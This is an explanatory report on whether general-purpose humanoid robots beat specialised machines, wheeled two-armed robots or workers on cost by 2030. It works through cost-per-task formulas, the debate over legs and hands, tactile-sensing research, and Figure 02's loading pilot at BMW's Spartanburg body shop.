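# Whether general-purpose humanoid robots have near-term uses that justify their human shape, and what on-board end-to-end models change

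## Humanoids, specialised robots and how to compare their costs

A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and a roughly human size, and most walk on two legs. Companies in China, the United States and Europe sell humanoids as machines that can do many jobs, from carrying boxes in a warehouse to helping with chores at home. They usually justify the shape by arguing that people built those places for human bodies. A buyer needs to know which jobs, between now and about 2030, a humanoid can do more cheaply than a machine made for that one job, a pair of arms on wheels, or a person. The robot's price isn't enough to settle this, because a cheap robot that often fails can have a high cost per completed task.

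### The machines and the models

Definitions of a humanoid differ on borderline cases. The draft robotics vocabulary from the standards body ISO (2025) defines a humanoid as a "robot with body, head and limbs, looking and moving like a human", and a note to the entry says that moving includes travelling on the lower limbs. On a strict reading, this excludes a torso on wheels, which some market counts include.

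A specialised robot, such as a welding arm, a conveyor or a robot vacuum, does one job or a narrow family of jobs. Industrial arms fit this class imperfectly, since ISO's definition of an industrial robot includes the word "multipurpose" and the same arm can weld car bodies or stack boxes. The gripper, the fixtures that hold the parts, the safety fence and the program tie an arm to one job. The cost of fitting all this to a workplace and a task is the integration cost, and a factory pays much of it again when the job changes. A general-purpose robot is supposed to avoid that repeated cost by taking on new tasks through new data or instructions, without new hardware. Makers of humanoids aim at this, but a humanoid that can move only one kind of crate is not general-purpose, despite its shape.

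A mobile manipulator is one or two robot arms on a wheeled base. It is the humanoid's closest rival because it also has arms and can move to where the work is. With a torso and two arms, it is hard to tell from a wheeled humanoid. The consultancy Bain (2025) expects the best short-term value from hybrids of roughly this kind, and less from general-purpose humanoids.

The other two terms concern software. In end-to-end learned control, trained neural networks turn camera images and other sensor readings into movements, without hand-written rules for each task. One important type is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cautions that recognising an object, choosing a movement the body can make and learning from the result are still separate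 requirements, so a model that is good at recognising a cup may still drop it. An on-board model runs on a computer inside the robot and needs no network connection to act. Neither term implies the other, since an end-to-end model can run on a distant server and a robot's on-board computer can run hand-written code.

Specialised machines far outnumber humanoids. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year before and over twice the number of seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). They installed more than 600,000 during the year, 59% of them in China, and the federation forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029. These figures cover only programmable arms with three or more axes, as IFR's *New World Robotics Data by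 International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026) specifies, so they exclude conveyors and vacuums. The federation puts 2025 sales of full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) for commercial and professional use at about 7,000, less than one for every 85 new industrial robots. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which carries the federation's text, adds that most present uses of humanoids "remain specialized and often require human teleoperation" (remote control by a person). It also lists the lack of a strong business case among the obstacles.

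### What an hour of robot work costs

Published estimates of a robot's hourly cost differ by a factor of more than fifteen. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Navin Chaddha and Minevich, 2026) gives the range in its title. *Robôs industriais podem custar de US$ 2 a US$ 40 por hora* (Jornal 24 Horas, 2026) lists $2 from the consultancy Roland Berger, $10 to $12 from the bank JPMorgan, and over $35 in some early industrial use. Much of the disagreement is about which costs to include. Roland Berger's $2 covers energy, software, connectivity and scheduled maintenance, but not buying or leasing the robot.

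A formula that includes everything looks like this:

C = (P/N + M)/H + E + a × w

C is the cost of one working hour. P is the robot's price plus integration, N the years of service, M the yearly upkeep and H the hours the robot works per year. E is the energy for one hour, a is the share of each hour in which a person helps the robot, and w is what that person costs per hour.

A hypothetical robot costs $100,000 including integration, lasts 5 years, needs $10,000 of upkeep a year and works 4,000 hours a year, or about two shifts. Purchase and upkeep come to $7.50 an hour, and energy adds $0.10. A person paid $30 an hour helps for a tenth of the time, which adds $3 and brings the total to $10.60. Excluding the purchase and the helper lowers the cost to $2.60 an hour, so an analyst could honestly arrive at a figure near $2.

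Real values for these terms are scattered and mostly come from other kinds of robot. *Models Matter* (2026), a paper on teaching a robot arm tasks in which it presses against objects, reports a cost of $30,000 for the arm with its gripper and controller. Mounting hardware, safety documents and consumables raised the total to about $40,000, and setup and personnel raised it to about $60,000, twice the price of the arm, although the work needed no vision system or custom tooling. The paper treats energy as negligible beside the hardware, and E can safely stay small in most comparisons. For upkeep, a source reproduced in *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark that scores robot navigation by its economics, suggests 10–20% of the purchase price a year for ordinary service robots, with more for humanoids if they need a specialist technician. The invented robot's upkeep is at the low end of that range.

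A humanoid's hourly cost depends heavily on how many hours it works. Huxiu's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026) examines a securities filing in which Agility Robotics, the American maker of a humanoid called Digit, puts the robot at about $200,000, deployment at $20,000, and software and maintenance at $36,000 a year for five years. The company assumes the robot will work about 120 hours a week, or 31,000 hours over the five years. That comes to $12.90 an hour before energy and human help, against $30.50 for the worker in Agility's comparison. If the same robot worked only one shift, or about 2,000 hours a year, it would cost $40 an hour. The 31,000 hours are a planning assumption, and no robot has yet worked that long. Batteries are one reason to doubt such schedules. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* reports that most humanoids run only two to four hours on a charge, while human shifts last eight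 to twelve. Swapping batteries or charging quickly can close the gap, but the equipment adds to the cost.

Long operating hours strengthen the case for specialised systems as well as humanoids. In *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop*, Edwards (2026) argues that a company running around the clock could spend the same money on a specialised system, get more throughput and recover the money sooner. Edwards has an interest in making this argument, having co-founded Plus One Robotics, whose parcel-handling systems compete with humanoids. The argument still holds for any job that stays the same for years.

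The hardest term to estimate is *a*. Under full teleoperation it is 1, and the hypothetical robot then costs $37.60 an hour, more than the worker it was meant to replace. Edwards thinks one supervisor can look after 50 or more robots that need help only with unusual cases, which would make *a* about 0.02 or less. Some laboratory measurements are nearly as low. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a person had to intervene for 21 of 2,472 seconds of running time on one task and 42 of 1,365 on another, or roughly 1% and 3%. But these figures count only hands-on work, and an employer also pays for waiting. If someone stands beside a single robot all day in case it gets stuck, *a* is 1 no matter how rarely that happens. The paper estimates that ten such robots would occupy between 8.5% and 31% of one operator's time, but warns that averages don't account for several robots needing help at once.

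### What a completed task costs

Customers want finished tasks, so the hourly figure needs two more ingredients, speed and reliability:

Cost per completed task = C/(r × p) + F × (1 − p)/p

Here r is the number of attempts per hour, p the success rate (the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task) and F the cost of one failure. Each success takes 1/p attempts on average, of which (1 − p)/p fail, and the robot's time for each attempt costs C/r. F covers broken goods, scrapped parts and a stopped line. The time helpers spend resetting the robot belongs in a, so including it in F as well would count it twice.

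Suppose the invented robot makes 60 attempts an hour and succeeds in 95% of them. If each failure costs $1, because someone has to pick up a dented box, a completed task costs $0.24. If each failure costs $20, a completed task costs $1.24. A worker who earns $30 an hour and does 90 tasks an hour costs $0.33 per task, though this slightly understates the worker's cost because it assumes the worker never fails. At the same price and success rate, the robot is therefore about a quarter cheaper than the worker in the first job and nearly four times as expensive in the second.

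The table changes one input at a time.

| Invented robot | Cost per hour | Cost per task, failure costs $1 | Cost per task, failure costs $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $10.60 | $0.24 | $1.24 |
| Costs $50,000 instead of $100,000 | $8.10 | $0.19 | $1.19 |
| Succeeds 99% of the time instead of 95% | $10.60 | $0.19 | $0.38 |
| Works 2,000 hours a year instead of 4,000 | $18.10 | $0.37 | $1.37 |
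| Needs a person all the time | $37.60 | $0.71 | $1.71 |

When a failure costs $1, halving the robot's price and raising its success rate to 99% are worth about the same. When a failure costs $20, the lower price saves 5 cents per task and the higher success rate saves 86 cents. Even if the robot and its maintenance were free, each task would still cost $1.11. To match the worker's cost per task, the robot has to succeed about 99.2% of the time when a failure costs $20, but only 88% of the time when it costs $1. Reliability and the cost of failure can therefore matter more than the robot's price, so a sensible first job for a humanoid is one in which mistakes cost little.

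This problem is worse on production lines, because one robot's failure can hold up the others. In *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*, Fang, Tao and Li (2026) consider a line of 50 stations. If each station succeeds 99% of the time, the line completes a cycle without a fault only about 60% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times). At 99.9% per station the figure is 95%, and at 99.99% it is 99.5%. Fang and colleagues, who work for a robotics company as well as for universities, conclude that the need for on-site staff falls away within a narrow range of reliability. The calculation assumes that stations fail independently, but even if they don't, a line is generally less reliable than its individual stations.

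The formula has a similar weakness. It assumes that every attempt starts afresh, but a failed attempt can damage an object or, as Gao and colleagues note, leave the robot in a position from which its original plan cannot continue. It also treats a and p as independent, though in practice they are linked, since a person who steps in early prevents failures, and withholding help to save wages can cause them. Success rates alone can also miss the largest difference in cost, as an experiment in *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) shows. The paper compared two rules for deciding when a practising robot should stop retrying and get human help. The robot succeeded in 79% of attempts under one rule and 66% under the other, and robot time per success differed by only 15%, but human time per success went from 2.3 seconds to 10.4. There were only eleven interventions, and the paper attributes most of the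 extra human time to causes other than the rule, so the comparison does little to settle which rule is better.

Specialised robots are usually faster than humanoids. In parcel sorting, Edwards puts the best humanoid demonstrations at about 1,000 picks an hour and specialised robots at 1,300 to nearly 3,000. At equal hourly cost and reliability, a robot that works three times as fast costs a third as much per parcel. General-purpose arms can also be slow. *Models Matter* estimates that its arm would do in 24 hours about 75% of what a person does in an eight-hour shift, which is about a quarter of the person's pace.

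A general-purpose robot has to make up for this through P and N. When a product changes after two years, much of the money spent on a specialised machine's fixtures and programming is lost, while a robot that can learn the next job keeps its value. Fang and colleagues calculate a minimum batch size by adding the fixed cost to the cost of switching to a new product, then dividing the sum by the margin on each unit, so cheaper switching makes smaller batches worthwhile. The best economic case for a general-purpose machine is therefore in the many tasks that are each too rare or too varied to justify a specialised one. This case depends on new tasks being cheap to learn, which could benefit a robot with wheels as much as one with legs.

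When Huxiu's article appeared in September 2026, some companies had published prices and others hours or output, but none had completed the formula for a real site by releasing the price, working hours, human interventions and actual savings for the same project.

### What could change by 2030

Near-term here means deployments up to about 2030. In its 2025 report, Bain expected humanoids to start picking up storage bins, stacking pallets and feeding parts to production lines within three years. Hotel cleaning, laundry and hospital deliveries would follow within five years, and open-ended work such as helping to care for the elderly within about ten. Only the first two groups of tasks are near-term by this definition.

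Cost estimates for these years differ widely. Bain's *Humanoid Robots at Work* predicted in 2025 that within five years robots would do a wide range of physical tasks at a cost that rivals or beats human labour. A September 2026 study by the AI company Anthropic, covering 19,000 tasks in about 900 American occupations, was much less optimistic. The Korean news article *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026) reports its finding that robots of all kinds can already do 74% of physical work under suitable conditions, but are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of tasks. For example, a robot can weld, but also automating the related work (moving large parts, climbing ladders, checking quality) would cost about five times as much as a person.

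Anthropic's outlook is based on robot prices continuing to fall at their past rate of about 3% a year, in which case robots would take some 40 years to become the cheaper choice for 10% of tasks. Humanoids are a new product, so their prices may well fall faster, and they would need to for humanoids to become competitive in the near term. McKinsey says current prototypes cost $150,000 to $500,000 each and that this must fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 for humanoids to compete with human labour across mainstream industries. At 3% a year, even the smallest of these drops, from $150,000 to $50,000, would take 36 years.

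## Arguments for and against a human shape

A lower price will help humanoids only if their shape lets them do something that a cheaper body can't. Supporters give four reasons to think it does. Buildings and tools already fit human bodies. A plant can automate one job at a time without rebuilding anything. Recordings of people are easier to use as training data for a robot with a humanlike body. And a company that sells one design for many jobs can make it in large numbers. Many people on both sides of the debate sell the kind of robot they favor.

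### What the shape is supposed to gain

RethinkX argues in *Why will the humanoid form dominate rather than specialized robots?* (2026) that people designed every doorway, staircase, vehicle, tool and control panel around the human body, so a humanoid can use them all as they are. The think tank also predicts that robots will push the marginal cost of labour towards zero, a forecast that depends on general-purpose robots arriving soon. McKinsey, which advises companies on automation, agrees that a humanlike footprint helps at older sites.

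Stairs are the best evidence for the view that robots need a human shape to work in buildings designed for people. But a robot only has to be narrow enough to fit through a doorway or tall enough to reach a shelf, and wheeled robots can use the ramps and lifts that serve trolleys and wheelchairs.

Legs add little to a robot's reach. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) compares computer models of 25 two-armed robots by testing which directions an arm could point a tool in at each of 10,075 positions. Direction matters because an arm that can touch a cup from the side can't necessarily pick it up from above. In a vertical slice through the right shoulder, the humanoid could reach 55% of positions at best and a wheeled robot with a lift 53%. The humanoid had more freedom to turn the tool, averaging 41% of directions against 33%. But at a table set to the best height for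 each robot, the wheeled robot scored 68% with the tool pointing forward and 63% with it pointing down, while the humanoid scored below 60% for both.

New buildings may also be designed less around people. The research firm Gartner (2026) predicted in April that half of the new warehouses in developed markets would be "robot-centric" by 2030, with humans optional. Existing warehouses will outnumber these for a long time, so the argument that a human shape suits buildings made for people still applies at old sites.

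A human shape could also allow gradual automation. A plant that keeps its layout could put a robot at one worker's station this year and at another next year, and a person could take over whenever the robot broke down. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes the hope as making humanoids "plug compatible" with humans, and calls it a fantasy for decades to come. Brooks began building humanoids in 1992 and later sold thousands of them, but his current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots.

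A humanoid may save little on integration. Agility budgets $20,000 to deploy a Digit, while installing the laboratory arm in *Models Matter* added about $30,000 to its price. On these figures, the humanoid saves $10,000 on installation but costs $170,000 more to buy. The comparison is rough because the two robots do different work, but it suggests that a humanoid would have to change jobs many times before the savings on installation covered its higher price. Separating the robot from people also reduces the savings, and McKinsey notes that Digit still works in partly separated areas for safety reasons.

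Figure, an American humanoid maker, relies heavily on the argument that everyday video of people can teach humanoids new skills. In a passage that Brooks quotes, the company claims this is possible because humanoids' "perspectives and kinematics mirror our own". According to a press report in the same essay, Tesla has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they do tasks such as folding a T-shirt. University researchers Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Humanoid Factors*, that humanoids can learn from large stores of human recordings that most other robots can't use.

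When a robot learns by imitating people, its likeness to them matters mostly in the arms, the hands and the position of the cameras. It doesn't need legs to imitate someone folding a shirt at a table. It may not need humanlike hands either. The company Physical Intelligence, whose demonstration robots have simple grippers, has described how skills begin to transfer from human video to robots as its models grow.

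Figure's chief executive argues for the human shape on grounds of volume, contrasting millions of specialised designs with "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks". Tesla's chief executive has said that its humanoid, Optimus, could bring in $30 trillion in revenue. Both men need buyers and investors to believe that humanoids will sell in large numbers, but the economics of volume are sound in principle. If a robot costs $1 billion to develop, that works out at $200,000 per robot when 5,000 are made and $1,000 when a million are made.

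However, a wheeled robot with two arms could spread its development cost in the same way, and a software update could give it a new job just as quickly. Industrial arms already sell in far larger numbers than humanoids. Making a humanoid cheaper can also narrow the range of jobs it can do. McKinsey advises makers to choose joints, payload and computing power to suit the first jobs, such as carrying storage bins, instead of paying for abilities used only in later jobs. It also notes that the Chinese company Unitree has priced humanoids below $10,000, but with limited safety features and almost no payload.

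### Dishwashers, wheels and falls

*Beyond the humanoid hype* (Moulin, 2025) compares a humanoid with a dishwasher for washing dishes. Moulin runs Exotec, which sells specialised warehouse robots. By his figures, a dishwasher costs about $1,000 and a humanoid $50,000 to $250,000, and the dishwasher is also faster. Even the cheapest humanoid would have to replace 50 such appliances, or do work that no appliance does, to justify its price.

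Moulin applies the same reasoning to warehouses. Even if a humanoid became as fast and agile as a person, and cheaper, an owner who wanted still more speed would have to redesign the process around specialised machines, which they could have done from the start. The argument is good for jobs that are frequent and predictable enough to justify the redesign.

The dishwasher example is incomplete, because a dishwasher doesn't clear the table, scrape the plates or put the glasses away. People still do those jobs by hand because the jobs vary too much for a cheap machine. Moulin accepts that humanoids could make sense in homes and other places where tasks vary widely, if prices fall and abilities improve. For these kitchen jobs, a humanoid competes with a person or a two-armed robot on wheels, not with the dishwasher.

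On a flat floor, wheels have most of the advantages. *X2-N* (2026), which describes a humanoid that can walk and roll, notes that repeated foot contacts use extra energy, especially over long distances. According to Gartner (2026), humanoids cost several times as much as robots such as a wheeled base with a telescopic arm, but handle less work and spend less time in service. Even RethinkX concedes that wheeled robots may be cheaper in a flat, single-storey warehouse.

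*Pixel* (2026) presents a robot that keeps only the useful parts of a humanoid. It has a base that rolls in any direction, a vertical lift that stays stable without active balancing, a torso that bends to extend the arms' reach, and simple grippers instead of fingered hands. The lift lets it work at heights from the floor to high shelves, which is much of what people mean when they say a robot should fit a human space.

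Legs also bring a danger that wheels mostly avoid, because a two-legged robot that loses power falls over. Brooks warns that small humanoids give a misleading impression of this risk. If a robot becomes s times as large in every direction, its mass grows by s³, so a robot twice the size has eight times the mass and needs about eight times the energy to make the same movements. The energy released in a fall grows even faster:

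E = m × g × h

A falling robot releases energy mgh, where m is its mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and h the height through which its weight drops. Doubling all the robot's dimensions multiplies m by 8 and h by 2, so the larger robot falls with 16 times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size humanoid while it walks, and standards bodies are still writing safety rules for robots that can fall.

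### Hands and touch

Brooks considers hands the most serious problem for humanoid robots. A robot that takes over existing jobs has to handle objects about as well as a person does, and no robot hand comes close. Brooks says nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use, so factories rely on suction cups and grippers with two parallel fingers, much as they did decades ago.

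Figure and Tesla hope to solve this with end-to-end learning from video. Brooks argues that they have misunderstood why such learning worked before. Its great successes were in speech recognition, image labelling and language, and in each case engineers first put the data into a form that suited the problem. Speech systems, for example, typically cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split these into frequency bands before learning begins. Much of that preparation came from older technology for storing and transmitting speech. People have no comparable technology for recording and replaying touch.

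Brooks then shows how much people depend on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. In a laboratory video, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and needs four times as long. Brooks concludes that video alone can't teach dexterity, and that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

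The most damaging reply to Brooks came within three months. He had cited *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a set of 15 everyday challenges from Benjie Holson, a colleague at Robust.AI, as a sign of how far robots had to go. Physical Intelligence's robots then completed 11 of them, including turning a key in a lock, spreading peanut butter and washing a greasy pan, using cameras and simple grippers with no force sensing. Holson says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that he had expected the key and the peanut butter to need force sensing. A camera on the wrist can partly replace it by showing how the fingers and the object bend under pressure.

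Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52% on these tasks, with under nine hours of data collection for most of them. This is strong evidence that such tasks can be learned without touch, but the robot is far from a working product. Holson thinks a different table, lighting or sock might make it fail. Even so, he now expects useful home robots to take at least six years, down from his earlier estimate of at least fifteen.

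These results also weaken the case for fingered hands, since they came from robots with two-finger grippers. Physical Intelligence failed at two of the hardest tasks for mechanical reasons. Its gripper was too wide to fit into a shirt sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which the rules didn't allow. A humanlike hand may help with such tasks. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era peeled an orange with its hands alone, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot.

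Touch helps with handling objects that are out of sight. A reader of Brooks's essay objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and holds a job. Brooks replied that a person without touch can't reach into a bag, recognise the objects inside and pull out the right one. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (Yang, Tangri and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar task at the Toyota Research Institute, in which a robot arm had to take a marker out of an opaque bag. The arm succeeded in 22% of attempts with only external cameras, 50% with a wrist camera added, and 82% with touch sensors added instead.

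Each figure comes from 60 attempts by one type of robot, but the same pattern appeared when the arm wiped a whiteboard. With the wrist camera on, touch made no difference when the arm placed a rigid block in a box. Yang and colleagues fitted their sensors to a two-fingered gripper, so a robot can gain much of the benefit of touch without a human-shaped hand.

Other research teams have started to record touch on a large scale, which Brooks said nobody had a tradition of doing. In *Spark-0*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 hours of data from 32 people who wore pressure-sensing gloves while handling objects. The same gloves fit a robot hand. Training with the touch data instead of discarding it raised success from 52.5% to 71.7% on a benchmark where the robot had only cameras. On a real robot with touch sensors, success rose less, from 44% to 52%. Each glove has 320 usable sensing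 points, about 2% of the number of receptors in a human hand.

Smaller studies of fingered hands found larger gains. In *SoTa* (2026), adding 150 human demonstrations per task, recorded with a touch-sensitive glove, raised average success from 22.8% to 45.9%. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported 70% success on five tasks, including turning a single page and screwing in a light bulb. The best rival method that used both vision and touch reached 29%. Some of the team work for Sharpa, which makes the hand. They needed 150 demonstrations on the robot for each task as well as 1,000 from people, so human recordings reduced the work of teaching the robot but did not eliminate it.

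A humanlike hand has an advantage in these experiments because people can record data for it by wearing a glove. But the robots still fail too often to be useful. The hypothetical robot in the cost comparison had to succeed 88% of the time to match a worker's cost, even when each failure cost only $1, and none of the average success rates in these experiments comes near that. Factories usually require a much higher rate. In Mobile Industrial Robots' *Humanoids or purpose-built robots?*, an executive at the robot-arm maker Universal Robots says that a system that fails once in a hundred cycles can't be deployed. Mobile Industrial Robots sells wheeled robots, so it has a commercial interest in publishing such views.

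The human hand is not clearly the best design for a robot. *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (2025) notes that the first winner of Amazon's contest for picking objects off shelves used suction, and that people with six working fingers on a hand can tie shoelaces one-handed. A buyer who needs to lift only one kind of object should choose whatever holds it best. Fingers are worth their cost when the objects and tools change often, and when a simpler gripper would fail or need frequent replacement.

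### Which parts of the body a job needs

A humanoid combines legs, two arms, fingered hands, human height and a face, but a buyer could pay for them separately. Liu and colleagues classify robots by these kinds of features, from a fixed torso with arms, through a wheeled version and a two-legged one without dexterous hands, to a full humanoid with both legs and dexterous hands. They don't require a realistic face even for the full humanoid. People nearby need to read a robot's posture, gaze and direction of approach, and a robot that looks too human can lead them to expect more understanding than it has. RethinkX, by contrast, counts the familiar shape as an advantage because people find it less unsettling to work beside.

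The table gives a judgement of which parts of the human shape five typical jobs need. A weld fixture (second row) is a frame that holds metal pieces in position for welding.

| Job | Legs | Two arms | Fingered hands | Human height | Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving boxes on a flat floor | No | Useful for large boxes | No, grippers or suction cups are enough | No, a lift gives the same reach | No |
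| Loading a weld fixture | No | Useful for long parts | No, a gripper can suit the part | Only enough to reach the fixture | No |
| Climbing to inspect pipework | Yes | Only for ladders or valves | Only for ladders or valves | No, but a narrow body helps | No |
| Tidying a home | Only if there are stairs | Yes | For some chores | Reach from floor to shelf | No |
| Greeting visitors | No | For gestures | No | Useful for eye contact | Useful, though a screen may do |

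Only the inspection job clearly needs legs. In *SafeGuard ASF*, Canh, Viet and colleagues (2026) studied using the Unitree G1 humanoid to patrol factories with no people in them and look for fires, overheating pipes and intruders. In their plant, 23% of the critical equipment stood on pipe racks 2 to 4 metres above the ground, where a robot confined to the ground floor could not reach it. Some passages were only 0.6 metres wide. The G1 is 0.45 metres wide and needed no changes to the existing stairs and walkways.

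However, the plant existed only in simulation, so the 23% is weak evidence of how common such layouts are. The real G1 walked around an indoor space, avoided obstacles and shook hands, but didn't inspect any pipes. All the researchers work for Strike Robotics, the company developing the system. Their success rates also deserve some caution, because the 92% they report for the fire scenario isn't possible with 20 trials, where each success adds 5 percentage points.

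The study is also better evidence for legs than for a human shape. In its main example, the robot finds a hot pipe with a thermal camera and traces the fault to a stuck valve, which the system resets remotely. The robot never uses its hands, and the researchers leave valve-turning for future work. They compare their software with a simpler set of rules but don't compare the G1 with any other body. Canh and colleagues mention that four-legged robots have already inspected offshore platforms and monitored construction sites. A humanoid would have a clearer advantage if the job also involved climbing ladders or turning valves by hand.

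### How soon forecasters expect humanoids at work

The consultancies expect humanoids to do easy jobs in enclosed areas first. In 2025, Bain forecast that humanoids would be picking bins and feeding production lines within three years, and it expects those early robots to work in closed areas with little traffic. McKinsey says full-scale deployment is "years away" but doesn't give a date. It counts about 50 companies with ambitions in humanoids, fewer than ten of which have reached scaled pilots or pre-commercial deployments.

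In January 2026, Gartner predicted that fewer than 100 companies would take humanoids beyond experiments in manufacturing and supply chains through 2028, and that fewer than 20 would use them in production. This is compatible with Bain's timetable, since a first commercial use at a handful of sites would fit both forecasts. Gartner recommends that most companies choose robots that aren't limited to a human design, such as one with a wheeled base and a telescopic arm.

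Whether these forecasts come true will depend partly on what people call a humanoid. Brooks expects plenty of humanoids within fifteen years, but thinks most will have wheels, some will have one or three arms, and many will have grippers instead of hands. Sales of such machines could make an optimistic forecast come true without showing that robots need legs.

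## Car factories: Figure 02 at BMW and Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz

Specialised robots already do much of the work in a car factory, so a humanoid there has to compete with them as well as with people. BMW Group counts more than 2,000 robots in the body shop of its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where machines do 99% of the welding. About 1,000 people also work in the shop, and one of their jobs is to take steel parts out of racks and place them where a welding robot can reach them. BMW gave this job to a humanoid in 2025. Mercedes-Benz has since tested another humanoid on a related job, picking loose brackets out of bins and arranging them in the order the production line needs.

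### Figure 02 at Spartanburg

Figure 02, Figure's second humanoid, stands about 170 cm tall, weighs 70 kg and can carry 20 kg, according to BMW Group (2024). BMW first tried it at Spartanburg in 2024. After that test, The Robot Report wrote that there were no Figure robots at the plant and no definite timetable for using them commercially. A longer pilot followed in 2025.

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes how the robot took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and loaded them onto a weld fixture. Once the fixture's door opened, the robot had 37 seconds to load three parts. It had 2 seconds to place each part within 5 mm of its correct position. Ordinary six-axis industrial arms then welded the parts and fed them into the main line. The target for the whole cycle was 84 seconds.

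BMW Group reports that the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and moved more than 90,000 parts in around 1,250 operating hours, during the production of more than 30,000 X3 cars. That is about 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. At three parts per car, the robot took about 150 seconds per car. The target was 84 seconds, so it averaged about 56% of its target pace.

The totals don't show whether Figure 02 usually met the 84-second target. The robot could load parts only when the line needed them, so a stoppage elsewhere would have lowered its average, and the 1,250 hours may include time it spent waiting. Interventions and repairs would have lowered the average too, and neither company separates these causes.

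Regular work took up only part of the pilot. BMW says the pilot lasted ten months and Figure says eleven, but 1,250 hours is only 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 working weeks. Figure also mentions "six months of daily runtime". It seems to have spent the earlier months largely on practice. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March a single Figure robot had worked only outside production hours, practising picking up and placing parts. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had said in February that a "fleet" of its robots was already performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. When Fortune published its article in April, one robot was doing the same limited task during live production. Assembly Magazine (2025) counts two robots over the whole pilot.

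Adcock's earlier claim about output was also somewhat high. In November 2024, BimmerLife (2024) reported Figure's claim that the robot could make up to 1,000 placements a day. It averaged about 720 per shift during the pilot. The robot "contributed" to 30,000 cars, but its share of each one was small. By BMW's count, a car body at Spartanburg starts as about 400 pieces of steel, and Figure 02 loaded three of them.

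Figure's reliability targets were for the robot to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift and never need a person to pause or reset it. In its account, Figure doesn't say how close the robot came to either target, but it refers to "every intervention logged", so there were presumably some. BMW says the robot positioned parts reliably, but gives no success rate.

A shift without interventions is a much harder target than getting all three parts right in 99% of cycles. To meet the 99% target, the robot has to place each part correctly about 99.7% of the time. At 24 cars an hour, that still allows an average of 2.4 bad cycles in a ten-hour shift. For 19 shifts out of 20 to pass without a bad cycle, the robot would have to succeed in about 99.98% of cycles, unless it could notice and correct its own mistakes.

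Figure 02's forearm broke more often than any other part. Figure says hardware failures were "minimal" and gives no count, but it explains why the forearm was difficult. The forearm has to provide three kinds of movement in a tight space and get rid of the heat. It also contained a circuit board that passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors, with cables that moved whenever the wrist did. In the next model, Figure 03, the company removed the board and the moving cables and connected each wrist's motor controller directly to the main computer. The tight space is partly due to the human shape, since an industrial arm can be as thick as its motors require.

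BMW also had to change the site. BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026) lists a revised safety concept with additional barriers and partitions, and better 5G coverage in the hall. BMW had to connect the robot to its production software through standard interfaces, and found that the people responsible for IT, occupational safety, production and logistics all had to be involved early. The integration cost should include all of this. The body shop was an easy place to start because automated vehicles already delivered almost all the material and the staff were used to robots, so a less automated factory would probably have more to change.

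Figure 02 learned its movements in a laboratory, and BMW says the transfer to stable shift work went faster than planned. If that holds for other jobs, it matters more than the number of parts the robot handled, because the case for general-purpose robots depends on teaching them new jobs quickly and cheaply. But the pilot covered only one job, so it doesn't show how much time or money a second would take.

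### What a fixed arm would have done

The obvious alternative to Figure 02 was another industrial arm, bolted to the floor between the racks and the fixture. Such arms routinely repeat a movement to within a fraction of a millimetre, so one could easily have met the 5 mm tolerance. Picking up the parts would have been harder. In Spartanburg's press shop, a crossbar feeder moves steel sheets from one press to the next. BMW Group says the line can run at up to 18 strokes a minute, which is 15 times Figure 02's average pace. But the feeder receives every sheet in a known position. After inspection, the finished parts go into containers for the body shop, where an arm would need either racks that hold each part in a precise place or a camera to find it. It would also need a gripper, or a set of grippers, to fit all three parts.

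All that is ordinary engineering, and BMW could afford to spend a good deal on it. Agility assumes a worker costs $30.50 an hour when it compares its Digit robot with human labor. At that rate, a person working Figure 02's 50-hour week would cost about $397,000 over five years. At Digit's price for purchase, deployment and maintenance, Figure 02 would cost about $400,000 over the same period, before energy and human help. On one shift, a humanoid at that price would barely break even if it never needed help and always kept up with the worker.

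A fixed arm would be the cheapest choice if an engineering firm could build and maintain the whole station for less than that. The laboratory arm in *Models Matter* cost about $60,000 with its setup. A production station would cost more because it needs a camera or special racks, custom grippers and a fence, but even at six times the price it would be cheaper than the worker. The budget doubles if the station runs two shifts.

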